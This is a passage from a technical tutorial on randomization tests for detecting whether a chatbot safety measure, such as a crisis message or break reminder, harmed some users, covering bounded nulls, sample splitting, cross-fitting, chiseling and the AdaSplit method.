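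| Difference in effects divided by its standard error | The average effects differ | No |

Fisher's exact test is the randomization test from the previous section applied to yes-or-no outcomes. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) describes the Mantel–Haenszel test as a common choice for data in several strata. This test adds up the "yes" outcomes among treated users across all the strata. It can combine weak evidence from many small groups if the effects go in the same direction. If the measure helps one group and harms another, the effects partly cancel out.

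### Whether the measure harmed anyone

A company can test whether a measure harmed some users in a group without assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. Suppose larger outcomes are worse, as with distress messages. The null hypothesis is then that $\tau_i \le 0$ for every user in the group, which Caughey and colleagues call a bounded null hypothesis. As the previous section explained, a one-sided randomization test with a suitable statistic is valid for this hypothesis as well as for the sharp null.

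Rejecting the hypothesis that a treatment had no effect also rejects every other hypothesis in which nobody's outcome rises, because no effect gives the largest p-value of these hypotheses. In an example from the 2018 paper by Caughey and colleagues, eight of 16 units received a treatment, and their average outcome was 1.13 higher than that of the other eight. The p-value was 0.040 for the hypothesis of no effect, 0.002 for the hypothesis that the treatment lowered every outcome by one, and 0.027 for the hypothesis that it lowered two outcomes and left the rest unchanged.

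The result holds for any statistic that never falls when a treated user's outcome rises or an untreated user's outcome falls. Examples are the difference in means and the Wilcoxon rank sum, which ranks all outcomes and adds up the ranks of the treated users. Caughey and colleagues prove that the result also holds if raising some users' outcomes increases the statistic most under the assignment that treats exactly those users.

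The ratio $t$ that Wu and Ding recommend for average effects does not meet the first condition. Suppose four users with the measure send 4, 4, 5 and 5 distress messages and four without it send 1, 1, 2 and 2. The ratio is 7.3. If one of the treated users had sent 25 messages instead of 5, the standard error would rise faster than the mean and the ratio would fall to 1.5, so greater harm would weaken the apparent evidence of harm. The absolute difference in means, a common two-sided statistic, does not meet the condition either. A company that wants to test for both help and harm can run two one-sided tests, each at the 2.5% level.

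For yes-or-no outcomes, the difference in proportions meets the condition. If 220 of 1,000 newly flagged users seek help with the crisis message, compared with 300 of 1,000 without it, the test shows that the message deterred at least one of them. In a group this large, the average effect gives a stronger result. The fall in help-seeking can't exceed the share of users deterred, and its approximate 95% lower limit is 4.8 percentage points, so the message probably deterred at least 4.8% of the group.

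But with a yes-or-no outcome, a test can reveal harm only where the average gets worse, whichever statistic it uses. The company would have to find a smaller group in which help-seeking falls, or use an outcome with more than two values.

### How many users were harmed

For outcomes that can take many values, Caughey and colleagues extend the test to the number of users harmed. To test whether the measure harmed at most $m$ users, the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the $m$ treated users with the worst outcomes would have had the best outcomes in the group without the measure. If the remaining users still give a small p-value, the analyst concludes that the measure harmed more than $m$ users.

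Suppose the results for the eight users had been reversed, so that those with the measure sent 2, 4, 4 and 5 messages and those without it sent 0, 1, 1 and 3. The treated users' ranks add up to 25. Only two of the 70 assignments give 25 or more, so the p-value is 0.03 and the analyst concludes that the measure harmed at least one user. To test whether it harmed only one, the analyst moves the user with five messages to the bottom of the ranking. The treated ranks now add up to 21, and 17 of the 70 assignments give 21 or more. The p-value is 0.24, so harm to one user could explain the result.

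The method is cautious because it allows for the worst case. Suppose a company gives a measure to 10 of 20 users, and each of those 10 sends more distress messages than any user without it. At the 5% level, the Wilcoxon version of the test can show only that the measure harmed at least three users.

The method needs a statistic based on ranks, with ties broken at random, and an assignment rule that treats users interchangeably. It therefore works when users are assigned by equal coin flips or when a fixed number of them are chosen at random, but not when households are randomised. Under these conditions, the analyst can calculate bounds for every possible size of harm, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated confidence.

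Ordinary test statistics are poor at detecting a few harmed users in a group that mostly benefits. Caughey and colleagues simulated 120 units, half of them treated. When the average effect was zero or negative, the difference in means and the Wilcoxon rank sum had almost no power to detect positive individual effects. The Stephenson rank sum, which gives extra weight to the largest outcomes, could detect them. It counts the subsets of $s$ units in which a treated unit has the largest outcome. Caughey and colleagues suggest $s = 10$ because much larger values make the test sensitive to single outliers.

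They applied this version to data on chromosome damage in 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who had not been exposed. With 90% confidence, exposure would increase the share of cells with chromosome gaps for at least 15 of the 40 people, and by at least five percentage points for at least nine. The exposure was not random, so these figures depend on the assumption that the matching made it as good as random.

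The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial of a teacher-training programme. Some single rank statistics suggested that only a small minority of the trained teachers had benefited, while a combination of several suggested that about half had. Trying several statistics and reporting only the strongest result would produce too many false positives. Kim and colleagues instead put the statistics on a common scale, take the largest and compare it with the distribution of that maximum over possible assignments, which keeps the test exact.

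Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, recommend a different rank statistic, based on the largest gap between the two arms' cumulative distributions. They prove that in large samples its bounds are at least as tight as the tightest that the two outcome distributions allow. They applied it to a trial that randomly assigned 2,200 people to vocabulary or mathematics training. Using the Wilcoxon statistic, they could conclude with 90% confidence that vocabulary training had raised the vocabulary scores of about a tenth of participants. Using the new statistic, they could conclude this for about a fifth.

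### When the statistic uses a fitted outcome model

The adjustment from the previous section, which subtracts each user's predicted outcome, is valid for the sharp null because the fitted model does not depend on the assignment. Under a bounded null, the assignment may affect some users' outcomes, and so may also affect the fitted model.

The conditions on the statistic can then fail. Suppose four users sent 0, 0, 1 and 3 distress messages in the week before a trial, and the last two receive the measure. In the following week, the last user sends six messages and the others send none. A linear regression on the earlier counts predicts −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 5.5 messages. The average residual is −0.5 for the treated users and 0.5 for the untreated, a difference of −1. If the last user had also sent none, the difference would have been zero. The six messages make the measure look beneficial because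 they raise the predictions for the treated users. A regression that includes both the assignment and the earlier counts also gives this user's outcome a negative weight in the estimated effect.

The test might still have an acceptable false-alarm rate in such cases, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the proof no longer applies. The analyst can restore the guarantee by fixing the prediction model before seeing the trial's outcomes. Each user's prediction is then constant, so a higher outcome for a treated user always raises the difference in average residuals. Du and Li show that their bounds on individual effects remain valid for any adjustment fixed in advance, however inaccurate. A company could fit the model to users from an earlier month or to a separate part of the trial's sample.

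A simple adjustment is sometimes enough. In the vocabulary trial, Du and Li fitted a model on half of the participants and ran the test on the other half. The lower bound for the median effect was −3 points without adjustment and −1 after subtracting each participant's pre-training score. The fitted model did no better at the median. When they analysed the full sample, using each half to fit the model for the other, the bound was −2 because combining the two results required a correction for multiple testing.

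A weighted difference in means still meets the conditions if the weights are fixed in advance and none is negative. Using a model's predicted effects as weights can break the second requirement, because some weights will be negative if the model predicts that the measure helps some users and harms others. A rejection then shows that the measure affected someone, but not that it harmed anyone.

### Effects that change sign

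A test for a difference in effects between groups does not show whether the measure harms one of them. The effects differ if the measure prevents four distress messages a month in one group and two in another, but the company should probably give it to both. They also differ if it prevents four in one group and causes two in the other, and then the company should withhold it from the second group.

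Whether effects vary in size can also depend on the scale. Suppose a measure reduces each user's messages from six to three in one group and from two to one in another. The effects are −3 and −1, but messages halve in both groups, so the effects are equal on a logarithmic scale. Ding and colleagues prove a general version of this, a theorem by G. E. H. Reuter. If the distribution of outcomes in one arm lies entirely above that in the other, some increasing change of scale makes the two distributions differ by a constant. But no increasing change of scale can turn an increase in a user's messages into a decrease.

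To show that the effect changes sign between groups, the company needs evidence of benefit in one group and of harm in the other. Suppose it predicted in advance that the crisis message would help some previously flagged users and deter some newly flagged ones. It can run a one-sided test in each group and make the combined claim if both p-values are 0.05 or less. No correction is necessary, because the company can make a false combined claim only if at least one of the tests gives a false positive. If the company would report any pair of groups with opposite effects, it should apply Holm's procedure to all the one-sided tests.

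This is a stricter requirement than a significant difference between groups. Suppose a trial includes 8,000 previously flagged users, half of whom get the message, and 36% of those who get it seek help, compared with 30% of those who don't. Among newly flagged users, 33 of the 150 who get the message seek help, compared with 45 of the 150 who don't. The two effects differ by 14 points, or 2.7 standard errors, so the message almost certainly works less well for newly flagged users. But the eight-point fall in their group is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a one-sided p-value just above 0.05, so the evidence that the message harms them is only suggestive.

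Effects can also be positive for some users in a group and negative for others. Caughey and colleagues combine a lower bound for the largest individual effect with an upper bound for the smallest, each at half the usual error rate. If the lower bound is above zero and the upper bound is below zero, the measure raised the outcome for at least one user and lowered it for at least one other. The difference in means can't show this, because its two bounds are the ends of an ordinary confidence interval around a single estimate, so the lower bound can't be above zero while the upper bound is below it. The analyst needs to apply a statistic that is sensitive to extreme effects, such as the Stephenson rank sum, once in each direction.

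## Why a fitted effect model needs a split sample, and what the split costs

A model of who benefits can make a randomization test more powerful, for example by giving more weight to the users whom the safety measure should affect most. But if the analyst fits the model to the same assignments that the test uses, the test produces too many false positives. This happens because the real assignment influenced the model, and therefore the test statistic, while the simulated assignments did not.

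The simplest effect model is a single number, the estimated average effect. An analyst might use it to pick the direction of the test, testing for a reduction in distress messages if the measure seems to reduce them and for an increase otherwise. A one-sided test at the 5% level on the same data then has a false-alarm rate of 10%, because a chance difference in either direction can cause a false alarm.

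The false-alarm rate rises as the model distinguishes more kinds of user. Suppose the group consists of equal numbers of daytime and night-time users. The analyst estimates the effect in each half, reverses the sign of any negative estimate and adds the two together. For the simulated assignments, the analyst reuses the sign reversals chosen for the real one. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two real estimates, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the sharp null, the real statistic is $|d_1| + |d_2|$. The simulated statistics can include negative terms and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the 5% threshold in a large group is about 2.33. When the measure has no effect, the real statistic exceeds this threshold in 19% of trials. With ten kinds of user, the false-alarm rate is about 94%.

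The analyst can remedy this in three ways: split the sample, refit the model for every simulated assignment, or fit a model that never uses the assignments. Refitting works only if the analyst repeats the whole calculation each time. *RAISE* (2026) gives an example with ten users in which the test shuffles the outcomes and refits the model, but then scores it on the unshuffled outcomes. The test gives a false alarm at the 5% level in 75 of 945 equally likely arrangements, a rate of 7.94%. A later section covers refitting and models that don't use the assignments.

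### Splitting the assignments

The analyst divides the users at random into a fitting part and a testing part, then fits the effect model to the fitting part. The randomization test uses only the testing part and re-draws only the assignments there, so the model is the same for the real assignment and the simulated ones. The false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ whatever the assignments in the fitting part, by the earlier argument for tests that hold some assignments fixed.

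Only the assignments need splitting. A model that predicts outcomes without using assignments can still learn from every user, so Zhang and Gao split only the assignments that go into the effect model. They also point out that if all groups share an effect model fitted to all the assignments, the groups' p-values can depend on each other. Holm's correction for multiple testing allows this dependence, but some others don't.

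The analyst must choose the split without looking at the assignments in the testing part. If the company randomised households, each household must also stay in one part, because otherwise the fitting part would reveal the assignments of relatives in the testing part.

### Known groups and discovered groups

If a company named its groups before the trial, it has a valid test that uses every user. Splitting the sample then makes sense only if the effect model adds more power than the split removes.

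An analyst who searches the data for groups splits the sample for a different reason, to keep some users out of the search. In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, Chiu (2025) starts from a fitted effect model and searches for a readable rule, such as "new to the chatbot and active at night, or previously flagged", that balances group size against effect size. Chiu warns that overfitting is a particular risk for small groups with large apparent effects, and relies on a split sample for valid inference.

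The testing part may contain few members of a discovered group. If the analyst in the earlier example had searched only half the users, the other half would have contained about 30 of the 60 Spanish-speaking night-time users.

### The loss of power

A z-score is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of users, so keeping a fraction $f$ of them for testing multiplies the expected z-score by $\sqrt{f}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.645. To have 80% power, the expected z-score must be 0.842 higher, or about 2.486. After a split, the power is therefore

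$$\Phi(2.486\sqrt{f} - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Share kept for testing | Expected z-score | Power | Cut in variance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.49 | 80.0% | None |
| 90% | 2.36 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.22 | 71.9% | 20% |
| 67% | 2.03 | 65.0% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.76 | 54.5% | 50% |
| 33% | 1.44 | 41.7% | 67% |
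| 20% | 1.11 | 29.7% | 80% |

An even split thus raises the share of real effects that the test misses from one in five to almost half. The loss is greater when the company tests several groups. If five groups share a 5% significance level equally, each is tested at the 1% level, where an even split reduces power from 80% to 47%.

In the crisis-message trial, the company would need about 740 newly flagged users to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in help-seeking from 30% to 22%. If it set aside half of the flagged users to fit the effect model, it would need about 1,480 in total.

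For groups named in advance, the company can avoid this loss by fitting the model to users outside the group. To test newly flagged users, it fits the model to previously flagged users, whose assignments the test holds fixed anyway. It can then swap the groups to test previously flagged users. Both p-values are valid, and the company can apply Holm's procedure to them. But the model has to predict effects in a group it wasn't fitted to, and the company is running the test because that group may respond differently.

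### When a split pays for itself

Suppose an assignment-free adjustment, applied to all $n$ users, gives an estimate with variance $V/n$. If we split the sample and keep a fraction $f$ of users for testing, the fitted effect model reduces $V$ to $rV$, but the test uses only $fn$ users. The variance is then $rV/(fn)$, so the split lowers it only if $r < f$. With half the users kept for testing, the effect model must cut $V$ by more than half, beyond what the assignment-free adjustment already achieves.

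The usual way of using an effect model may not cut it at all. Zhang and Gao's statistic is a standard one called augmented inverse probability weighting. If $\hat\mu$ is a user's predicted outcome, $\hat\tau$ the predicted effect and $e$ the probability of treatment, a treated user contributes

$$\frac{1}{e}\left[Y - \hat\mu - (1-e)\hat\tau\right] + \hat\tau.$$

When $e = 1/2$, a treated user contributes $2(Y - \hat\mu)$ and an untreated user contributes $-2(Y - \hat\mu)$, so the predicted effect cancels out. In a trial that assigns users by fair coin flips, the statistic is therefore the assignment-free adjustment applied to fewer users.

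In Zhang and Gao's simulations, a random even split generally gave smaller p-values than a test on all users, although it halved the number tested. But the full-sample test used the unadjusted difference in means. Because the simulated trials assigned users by fair coin flips, the improvement must have come from the outcome model, which needs no split.

With fair coin flips, an effect model can still help if the analyst uses it to decide how much each user counts. Suppose the users' contributions have equal variance. The best weights are then proportional to each user's CATE, $\tau(x)$. Compared with equal weights, they multiply the square of the expected z-score by

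$$1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the CATE within the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Doubling the squared z-score is equivalent to halving the variance, so an even split pays for itself only if $s$ is greater than $m$, even when the model is perfect.

Fitting weights on a split sample could increase power if the measure affects only some of the group. If it has the same effect on a quarter of the users and none on the rest, perfect weights multiply the squared z-score by four. After an even split, the expected z-score is still 41% higher than in the full sample with equal weights. If the measure affects more than half the group, an even split loses power.

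In Zhang and Gao's default simulation, the CATE has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.625 across all users. Perfect weights could therefore raise the squared z-score by at most about 63%, but they would need to raise it by 100% to make up for losing half the sample in an even split. This calculation assumes that the analyst picks the testing part at random. Zhang and Gao's adaptive method, AdaSplit, is instead designed to keep the users who are most useful for the test.

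### One split depends on the seed

The random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it determines which users go into the testing part. Suppose a trial has a full-sample z-score of 2.49, for a one-sided p-value of 0.006. If the analyst tests a random half with the same statistic, the z-score varies across seeds, with a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The p-value is below 0.05 for about 56% of seeds, and the middle 90% of seeds give p-values between 0.002 and 0.28.

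*A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) also found, in computational experiments, that the significance of split-sample p-values depended strongly on the split. An analyst who tries several splits can therefore report a misleading result, deliberately or by mistake. If the measure has no effect and the analyst reports the smallest p-value from five even splits, the false-alarm rate is about 17% instead of 5%. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, warn that researchers may look for a favourable split without meaning to. A company can prevent this by fixing the random seed and the analysis in advance, but it must then keep the split even if it turns out to be unusual.

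### Sorted groups and repeated splits

Chernozhukov and colleagues instead use many splits. In each split, they fit an effect model to the fitting part and use it to group the users in the testing part by predicted effect, for example into fifths. They then estimate the average effect in each group from the testing part's real assignments and outcomes. These sorted-group effects don't require the model to be accurate. If its predictions are mostly noise, the group averages will tend to be similar.

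To combine the splits, they report the median estimate and double the median p-value. The doubling allows for the fact that p-values from overlapping splits depend on each other. When the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most an $\alpha/2$ chance of a p-value of $\alpha/2$ or less, so the expected share of such splits is also at most $\alpha/2$. The median can be that low only if the share is at least one half. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most

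$$\frac{\alpha/2}{1/2} = \alpha.$$

This argument holds at any sample size if each p-value is exact and every split tests the same hypothesis. A company could therefore double the median of the randomization p-values for newly flagged users and keep the finite-sample guarantee. For sorted-group effects, the guarantee holds only in large samples because the p-values rely on normal approximations.

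Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to a trial of microcredit in 162 Moroccan villages, using 100 even splits of 5,551 households. Earlier studies had found little effect on average, but some households might still have gained while others lost. With one machine-learning method, the fifth of households with the highest predicted effects gained about 10,700 dirhams in yearly profit, with a 90% interval from 1,600 to 19,000. The fifth with the lowest predicted effects lost about 1,200, but the interval ran from a loss of 7,300 to a gain of 5,000. When households were ranked by predicted effect on monthly consumption instead, consumption in the lowest fifth fell by 342 dirhams, with an adjusted p-value of 0.10. A second method gave a fall of 309 and a p-value of 0.22. The trial provided good evidence that some households gained, but only weak evidence that any group lost.

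A company would have trouble acting on such a result because each split produces a new model and a different lowest fifth of users. The median effect therefore doesn't apply to any one group for whom the company could turn the measure off. The method can describe the average characteristics of the most and least affected users, which may suggest a group to test in a new trial.

Taking the median is also cautious. In simulations reported in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"* (Imai and Li, 2025), 95% intervals for sorted-group effects contained the true value almost 100% of the time. Imai and Li prefer cross-fitting, which uses each part of the sample in turn for testing and the other parts for fitting the model. Their version needs only one round of splitting, and the repeated-split method took about 40 times as much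 computation. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) develops this approach and adds tests of whether the sorted groups have equal effects and whether those effects follow the predicted order.

In *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"* (2025), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues used simulated trials of 1,000 people to compare several methods for testing, at the 5% level, whether the CATE was zero everywhere. The sequential method, which Stefan Wager had proposed for this problem, divides the sample into thirds and uses progressively more of it to fit the model before each test.

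| Method | False alarms, one split | Power, one split | False alarms, 100 splits | Power, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds for fitting, one-third for testing | 5.11% | 44.73% | 0.00% | 41.11% |
| Sequential | 4.65% | 62.71% | 0.03% | 64.68% |
| Simple cross-fitting | 8.40% | 81.01% | 0.81% | 84.25% |

Repeating the ordinary split meant the result no longer depended on a single seed, but it slightly reduced power. Simple cross-fitting, which ignores the dependence between its parts, gave too many false alarms with one split. It did best with 100 splits, though Chernozhukov and colleagues don't expect it to do as well outside this special problem, where the true effect under the null is easy to learn.

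They also simulated an analyst who picks the most favourable of five seeds. With Imai and Li's method, false alarms rose from 0.40% to 1.66%, still well below 5%, but the estimated difference between groups now averaged 0.14 when the true difference was zero. With the median of 100 splits, the bias was 0.03.

Averaging the estimates can recover more of the lost power than taking medians. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a central limit theorem for such averages. If each of $M$ random splits keeps a share $f$ for testing, the large-sample variance exceeds that of a full-sample test by a factor of

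$$\frac{1/f + M - 1}{M}.$$

For even splits, the factor is 2 with one split, 1.1 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. With cross-fitting it is exactly 1, because every user is in the testing part equally often. The theorem holds for any machine-learning method whose predictions converge as the sample grows, even if they converge to the wrong answer.

The result applies to large samples and gives no exact error rate for a group of 50 users. Fava also shows that the normal approximation can fail when the fitted model converges to a constant. This may happen if the measure affects everyone equally, so the approximation needs the most care in that case.

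Using many splits still leaves some randomness in the estimate. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, give a rule for adding splits until the remaining variation is acceptably small. They note that a researcher could still rerun the whole procedure until a desirable estimate appeared, but would gain less by doing so because the estimates vary less.

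### Shrinking a group step by step

A company that wants to find one definite group can use chiseling, a method that Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, introduced to waste less data than an ordinary split. To look for harm, the analyst codes the outcome so that larger effects are worse. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The analyst usually sets aside a small random part of the sample and fits a first effect model to it. The candidate group starts as everyone else.
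2. The analyst shrinks the group by removing the users with the lowest predicted effects, in this case those whom the measure seems least likely to harm.
3. The analyst looks at the removed users' assignments and outcomes, and refits the model with them included.
4. After repeating these steps until the model predicts harm for everyone left, the analyst tests whether the average effect in the remaining group is harmful. If the test finds nothing, the analyst can shrink the group further and test again.

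The method is valid because the direction of each cut depends only on data from outside the current group. The analyst has not used the outcomes of the people inside the group, so they remain a random sample of the users who fit the group's definition. A removed user cannot return, because the analyst has seen that user's data.

An ordinary split is the special case of chiseling in which the analyst never refits the model. Suppose the first model wrongly predicts that the crisis message harms long-standing users. An ordinary split carries that mistake through to the final group, whereas with chiseling, data from the first few long-standing users to leave the group may reveal it, and the analyst can then refit the model and change which users leave next.

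Testing several groups in succession uses up the permitted error rate. If $\alpha_t$ is the level of test $t$, the levels must satisfy

$$1 - \prod_t (1-\alpha_t) \le \alpha.$$

With an overall false-positive limit of 5%, an analyst who runs the first test at 2.5% can run a second at about 2.56%. The analyst also sets each later threshold to account for the earlier tests having found nothing. Because successive groups share most of their members, this adjustment makes the later thresholds less strict.

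Cheng and colleagues simulated trials with 100 characteristics, coin-flip assignment and effects that varied linearly with the characteristics. The share of people who benefited ranged from 50% to 1%. Chiseling outperformed the next-best method by 20 to 59% when each method used its best initial split. When the model had the wrong form, the advantage was 13 to 40%.

These figures measure expected utility rather than power. The utility of a reported group is its average effect multiplied by its share of the population, or zero if the method reports no group. An effect of five points in 20% of users therefore counts as one point. A method can score better by finding a group more often, or by finding a larger or more strongly affected one, so a 59% gain doesn't mean the method detects 59% more harmed groups. An analyst with real data wouldn't know the best initial split in advance, but chiseling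 still did better when Cheng and colleagues combined three initial splits and divided the error rate among them.

They also reanalysed a survey experiment in which Americans were more willing to support spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". In repeated tests on parts of the data, chiseling's best average utility was 32 to 141% higher than the next-best method's. Applied to all 36,501 responses, chiseling selected a group of about 4% of respondents for whom the wording changed support by 50 percentage points, compared with about 35 overall.

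For randomised trials, the main guarantee is that in large samples the probability of reporting a group without a positive average effect is at most 5%. This holds only if the tested groups are not too small a share of the sample and the chosen error rate is not extremely small. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to 5% even when the smallest tested group had 30 people. Cheng and colleagues prove an exact result for predicting a yes-or-no outcome and describe an extension to trials with such outcomes.

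If the company assigned the measure to each user by a separate coin flip, it could also finish with an exact randomization test. The analyst hasn't looked at the assignments of the users still in the group, so those assignments are still fair coin flips, and a single test of the sharp null in the final group would be valid at any sample size.

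## Choosing the split adaptively

Chiseling uses the data to decide which users leave a candidate group, whereas Zhang and Gao's method, AdaSplit, uses the data to choose the split itself. The analyst sees every user's characteristics and outcome from the start, and only the assignments are hidden. The analyst reveals assignments step by step to fit the effect model and runs the test on those that stay hidden. Which assignments are revealed depends on how well the analyst can guess them.

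### Guessing a hidden assignment

Suppose a company tests a break reminder and counts the days in the following month on which each user sends no distress messages, so a higher count is better. If the reminder strongly helps a certain kind of user, and one of them has an unusually high count, that user probably had the reminder.

Bayes' rule makes the guess precise. Let $e$ be the probability of treatment, and let $f_1(y \mid x)$ and $f_0(y \mid x)$ be the estimated probability densities of outcome $y$ with and without the measure for a user with characteristics $x$. The probability that the user had the measure is

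$$q = \frac{e\, f_1(y \mid x)}{e\, f_1(y \mid x) + (1-e)\, f_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The certainty of the guess is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. With fair coin flips and normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\hat\tau(x)\, r/\sigma^2)},$$

where $\hat\tau(x)$ is the predicted effect and $r = y - \hat\mu(x)$ is the residual. A guess is therefore certain only if both the predicted effect and the residual are large. The table shows four invented users, each with a predicted outcome of 20 days and noise of 4 days.

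| User | Predicted effect | Actual days | Chance of having had the reminder | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 26 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | +4 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +0.4 | 26 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | −4 | 26 | 18% | 82% |

### An effect model that averages over hidden assignments

The effect model builds on the R-learner, a standard method for estimating the CATE. The R-learner chooses the function $\tau$ that minimises

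$$\sum_i \left[\,Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i) - (Z_i - e)\,\tau(X_i)\right]^2,$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for treated users and 0 for untreated ones. An ordinary split would leave out everyone in the testing part, since their $Z_i$ must stay hidden. Zhang and Gao's version, the BaR-learner (short for Bayesian R-learner), keeps them in. For each hidden user it averages the squared error over the two possible assignments, weighted by the guess:

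$$q_i\left[r_i - (1-e)\,\tau(X_i)\right]^2 + (1-q_i)\left[r_i + e\,\tau(X_i)\right]^2.$$

With fair coin flips, a revealed user's squared error expands to

$$r_i^2 + \tfrac14\tau(X_i)^2 - (2Z_i - 1)\,r_i\,\tau(X_i),$$

and for a hidden user the average simply replaces $2Z_i - 1$ with $2q_i - 1$. For user 1, $2q_i - 1$ is 0.64. If that user did have the reminder, the guess already supplies almost two-thirds of what the real assignment would add to the last term. For user 3 it is 0.07, so the guess supplies almost nothing and the model gains much more from the real assignment.

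The guesses depend on the current effect model, so they tend to confirm it. If the model wrongly predicts that the reminder helps a certain kind of user, the guesses will put those with good months in the reminder arm, and the averaged loss will pull the estimated effect further in the wrong direction. Only revealed assignments can show the effect's direction, because with fair coin flips and the same noise in both arms, effects of +4 and −4 produce the same overall spread of outcomes.

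### The algorithm

AdaSplit alternates between fitting and revealing:

1. The analyst fits the outcome model $\hat\mu$ to everyone, without using assignments, and reveals a first set of assignments.
2. The analyst fits the BaR-learner to the revealed assignments and the guesses for the hidden ones.
3. The analyst recalculates every guess and moves the users with the least certain guesses into the fitting part, which reveals their assignments.
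4. The analyst repeats the second and third steps until a stopping rule ends the search.
5. Users with negative predicted effects leave the testing part. The analyst runs the randomization test in each group on the users who remain.

The stopping rule may depend on anything the analyst has already seen, such as whether the predicted effects have stopped changing, but not on the p-value in the testing part. An analyst who kept revealing assignments until that p-value looked good would be choosing among many tests.

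In the example, user 3 would move to the fitting part early, user 1 would probably stay in the testing part, and user 4 would leave the testing part in the last step even though the guess for that user is certain.

### Why the test remains valid

A split that depends on outcomes may look like cheating, but the p-value is still exact. Suppose the measure affected none of the users from one group who are still in the testing part at the end. Now imagine that the company's coins had landed differently for those users and the same for everyone else. No outcome would have changed. At the first step, the analyst would have seen the same characteristics, outcomes and revealed assignments, and would have revealed the same assignments next. The same is true of every later step, so the procedure would have ended with the same testing part and the same effect model. The analyst can therefore flip new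 coins for those users and run the ordinary test. (Any random choices within the procedure also have to stay fixed.)

The argument fails if the analyst looks at even a few hidden assignments. Suppose the measure has no effect and the analyst guesses correctly for 50 of 100 hidden users, as expected by chance. If the analyst then checks the guesses and drops 20 of the wrong ones, 50 of the remaining 80 are right. The chance of at least 50 heads in 80 fair coin flips is less than 2%, so the measure would appear to work.

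The assignments outside the group also have to stay fixed, because the outcome model is fitted to everyone's data. When the company tests newly flagged users, the measure may have changed the outcomes of previously flagged users. In that case, different assignments would have led to a different outcome model and different guesses. *The Reach of Treatment Effects* (Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a test can be invalid if the analyst re-draws everyone's assignments but leaves such a model unchanged.

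Cheng and colleagues trace step-by-step revelation to a 2018 paper by Lei and Fithian on testing many hypotheses at once. Duan and colleagues later used it to select a set of trial participants while limiting the expected share of those selected for whom the treatment did not work. AdaSplit uses the same kind of protection to divide assignments between a model and a test.

### How much power the adaptive choice saves

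With fair coin flips, a user with residual $r$ contributes $2r$ to the test statistic if treated and $-2r$ if not. User 2's residual is zero, so giving up that user's assignment doesn't weaken the test. User 1 contributes 12 or −12. If the reminder works as predicted, that contribution is positive 82% of the time, compared with half the time under the sharp null. Users like User 1 provide most of the test's power.

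Choosing the testing half adaptively can preserve much more power than choosing it at random. Suppose the effect is small and the same for everyone, and the residuals are normally distributed. The expected z-score is then proportional to the square root of the sum of squared residuals in the testing part. The half of users with the largest residuals, positive or negative, accounts for 93% of the full-sample sum, so testing them preserves 96% of the expected full-sample z-score. If the full-sample test has 80% power, testing this half has 77% power, compared with 54.5% for a random half.

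But in this example the fitting part gets only the remaining 7%. How much the model can learn from a user's real assignment, beyond the guess, depends on

$$4q(1-q)\,r^2.$$

When effects are small, $q$ is close to one half for everyone, and this quantity is largest for users with large residuals, who are also the most valuable for testing. The model would then learn little from the users it receives. User 2 is an extreme case, because the loss is the same under either assignment. Zhang and Gao's claim that the most useful assignments for fitting differ from the most useful for testing therefore holds only under some conditions. It holds well when effects are large compared with the noise, because the analyst can then guess assignments with near certainty instead of using the real ones. It also holds when predicted effects differ widely, because users like user 3, who have large residuals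 but small predicted effects, are useful to the model and nearly useless to the test.

The next table shows how often the best possible guess is right when the models are perfect, the noise is normal and the company assigns users by fair coin flips.

| Effect, in standard deviations of the noise | Assignments guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |

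It is also hard to guess from a yes-or-no outcome whether a user received the crisis message. If the message raises help-seeking from 30% to 36%, the probability that a user received it is 55% for those who sought help and 48% for those who did not. The hidden users would then add almost nothing to the effect model, and AdaSplit would fit it little better than an ordinary split of the same size.

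### The simulations

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and Gao simulated trials with 500 users in five groups and limited the family-wise error rate to 0.2. They compared AdaSplit with a random half split and with a randomization test that applied the plain difference in means to all users.

| Test | Power | Power with more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain test on all users | 0.27 | 0.21 |
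| Random half split | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| AdaSplit | 0.96 | 0.81 |

All three tests control false alarms at any sample size, so AdaSplit's higher power does not come from a looser standard of evidence. But the plain test is a weak baseline because it uses no outcome adjustment.

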